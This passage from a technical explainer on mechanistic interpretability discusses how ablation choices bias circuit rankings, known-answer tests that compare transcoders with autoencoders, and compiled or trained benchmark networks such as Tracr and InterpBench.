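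A feature is suspect if it appears in only one of two training runs with different seeds, but it may still be wrong if it appears in both. Olah's datapoint feature, for example, should appear in every run, because memorising the repeated point lowers the loss whatever the starting weights are.

The results of ablation tests depend heavily on what replaces the deleted parts. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of circuits of equal size. They scored each circuit by its KL divergence from the full model with everything else ablated, then measured how often it gave the full model's answer on new prompts. (For a task about comparing years, they counted correct answers instead.) In pretrained language models, the circuit with the better KL score did worse on new prompts in 18.0% of pairs when the deleted parts were replaced with activations from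 another prompt, 27.6% with average activations, and 41.2% with zeros. The circuits came from four automated search methods, so a researcher relying on the score could have discarded a better circuit that the search had already found.

Geng and colleagues attribute the wrong rankings to replacing the signals that a circuit's components receive from outside the circuit, which changes what the components compute. To test this, they took 100 wrongly ranked pairs and restored some of the full model's own signals, trying up to 50 combinations for each pair. In 96 cases, a restoration reversed the ranking and did so again on held-out prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of incoming connections was enough.

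This is good evidence that the surroundings matter, but the measure of which circuit is better is itself biased because it always used activations from other prompts. That partly explains why scores based on the same kind of ablation agreed with it most often. It also measures only behaviour, so even a perfect ranking wouldn't establish that the top-ranked circuit has the right mechanism.

### Tests with known answers

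If researchers know the mechanism in advance, they can compare the replacement with it directly. The language model in *Sparse Transformer*, with its known output vectors, allows this. For each of the 8,192 true vectors, the test finds the most similar vector that the replacement learned, then averages the similarities:

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j\cos(v_i,r_j).$$

The transcoder's output vectors scored 0.709 and the autoencoder's scored 0.465. The transcoder scored 0.564 for the directions that neurons read, but an autoencoder has no comparable score because it doesn't receive the layer's input. The transcoder's output vectors also scored higher with sixteen active features and with two other sparsity methods, each with three random seeds. In the closest comparison, the transcoder scored 0.559 and the autoencoder scored 0.365.

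As a baseline for these scores, the nearest of 8,192 random directions in the model's 256 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.24 to a given vector. The transcoder's average of 0.709 is far higher, but it still corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. That average could come from a mixture of vectors recovered almost exactly and others missed completely. It also doesn't penalise invented features, since the test only checks whether each true vector has a match.

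Transcoders have an advantage on this network because its neurons are already sparse. The same paper trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to copy one of the sparse layers. Each dense neuron drew most of its activity from about 150 sparse ones, so the dense layer has superposition with a known source. A harder test would be to fit a transcoder to the dense layer and check whether it recovers the original sparse neurons. However, the dense layer was trained only to match the sparse layer's outputs, so it may use a different mechanism.

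### Building a mechanism into a network

Researchers can also get a known answer by writing the mechanism as a program. RASP is a small programming language whose operations correspond to what attention and MLP layers can do, and the Tracr compiler turns RASP programs into transformer weights. The resulting networks are completely understood, but their weights look nothing like those that ordinary training produces.

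InterpBench, a collection of small transformers, tries to keep the known mechanism while making the weights more natural. It relies on strict interchange intervention training, which combines three losses:

$$L=\alpha L_\text{task}+\beta L_\text{swap}+\gamma L_\text{unused}.$$

Three losses can train a network to implement a program that adds three numbers as $(a+b)+c$, with one attention head assigned to hold $a+b$. The first rewards correct sums. For the second, the network runs on $(2,3,4)$, but that head's output is replaced with its output on $(5,1,7)$. The program gives $6+4=10$ after the same swap, so the network should also give 10. With only these two losses, the network could still compute part of the sum in components that the program doesn't use. The third loss therefore requires the answer to remain 9 when the output of an unused component is swapped.

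*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) uses this collection to test whether AI agents can work out what each part of a circuit does. Its benchmark has 84 circuits with 163 labelled components, about two per circuit, so these mechanisms are simple. The swaps also constrain only what each whole component contributes, not how an MLP layer computes its value. These networks are therefore a better test for methods that find circuits than for transcoders that replace a single layer.

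Success on such networks may not carry over to large models, because the training removes much of what makes large models hard to explain. The third loss discourages backup mechanisms, and because each variable is assigned to its own component, training does little to make components share work. Researchers have trained several circuits to pass through one MLP layer, hoping to produce neurons with several meanings, but stopped before checking whether any appeared.

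The circuit comparisons by Geng and colleagues give some direct evidence on this because they included ten artificial models from InterpBench. In these models, the KL score ranked the worse circuit higher in 8.7% of pairs with activations from other prompts, about half the rate in pretrained models. The search method EAP-IG found circuits that gave the full model's answer at least 99.7% of the time in every InterpBench model. The score misranked 2.5% of EAP-IG's circuit pairs in InterpBench models and 24.4% in pretrained models. For circuits found by Edge-SP, the score did slightly worse on the InterpBench models, misranking 16.2% of pairs compared with 13.2% in pretrained models.

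Models with known mechanisms are still useful for detecting bad tests. In one InterpBench model, the researchers compared the true circuit with altered versions of the same size. When they replaced the deleted signals with zeros, the KL score ranked the worse circuit higher in 71.7% of comparisons. In those cases, the higher-ranked circuit gave the full model's answer 61 percentage points less often, on average, than the lower-ranked one.
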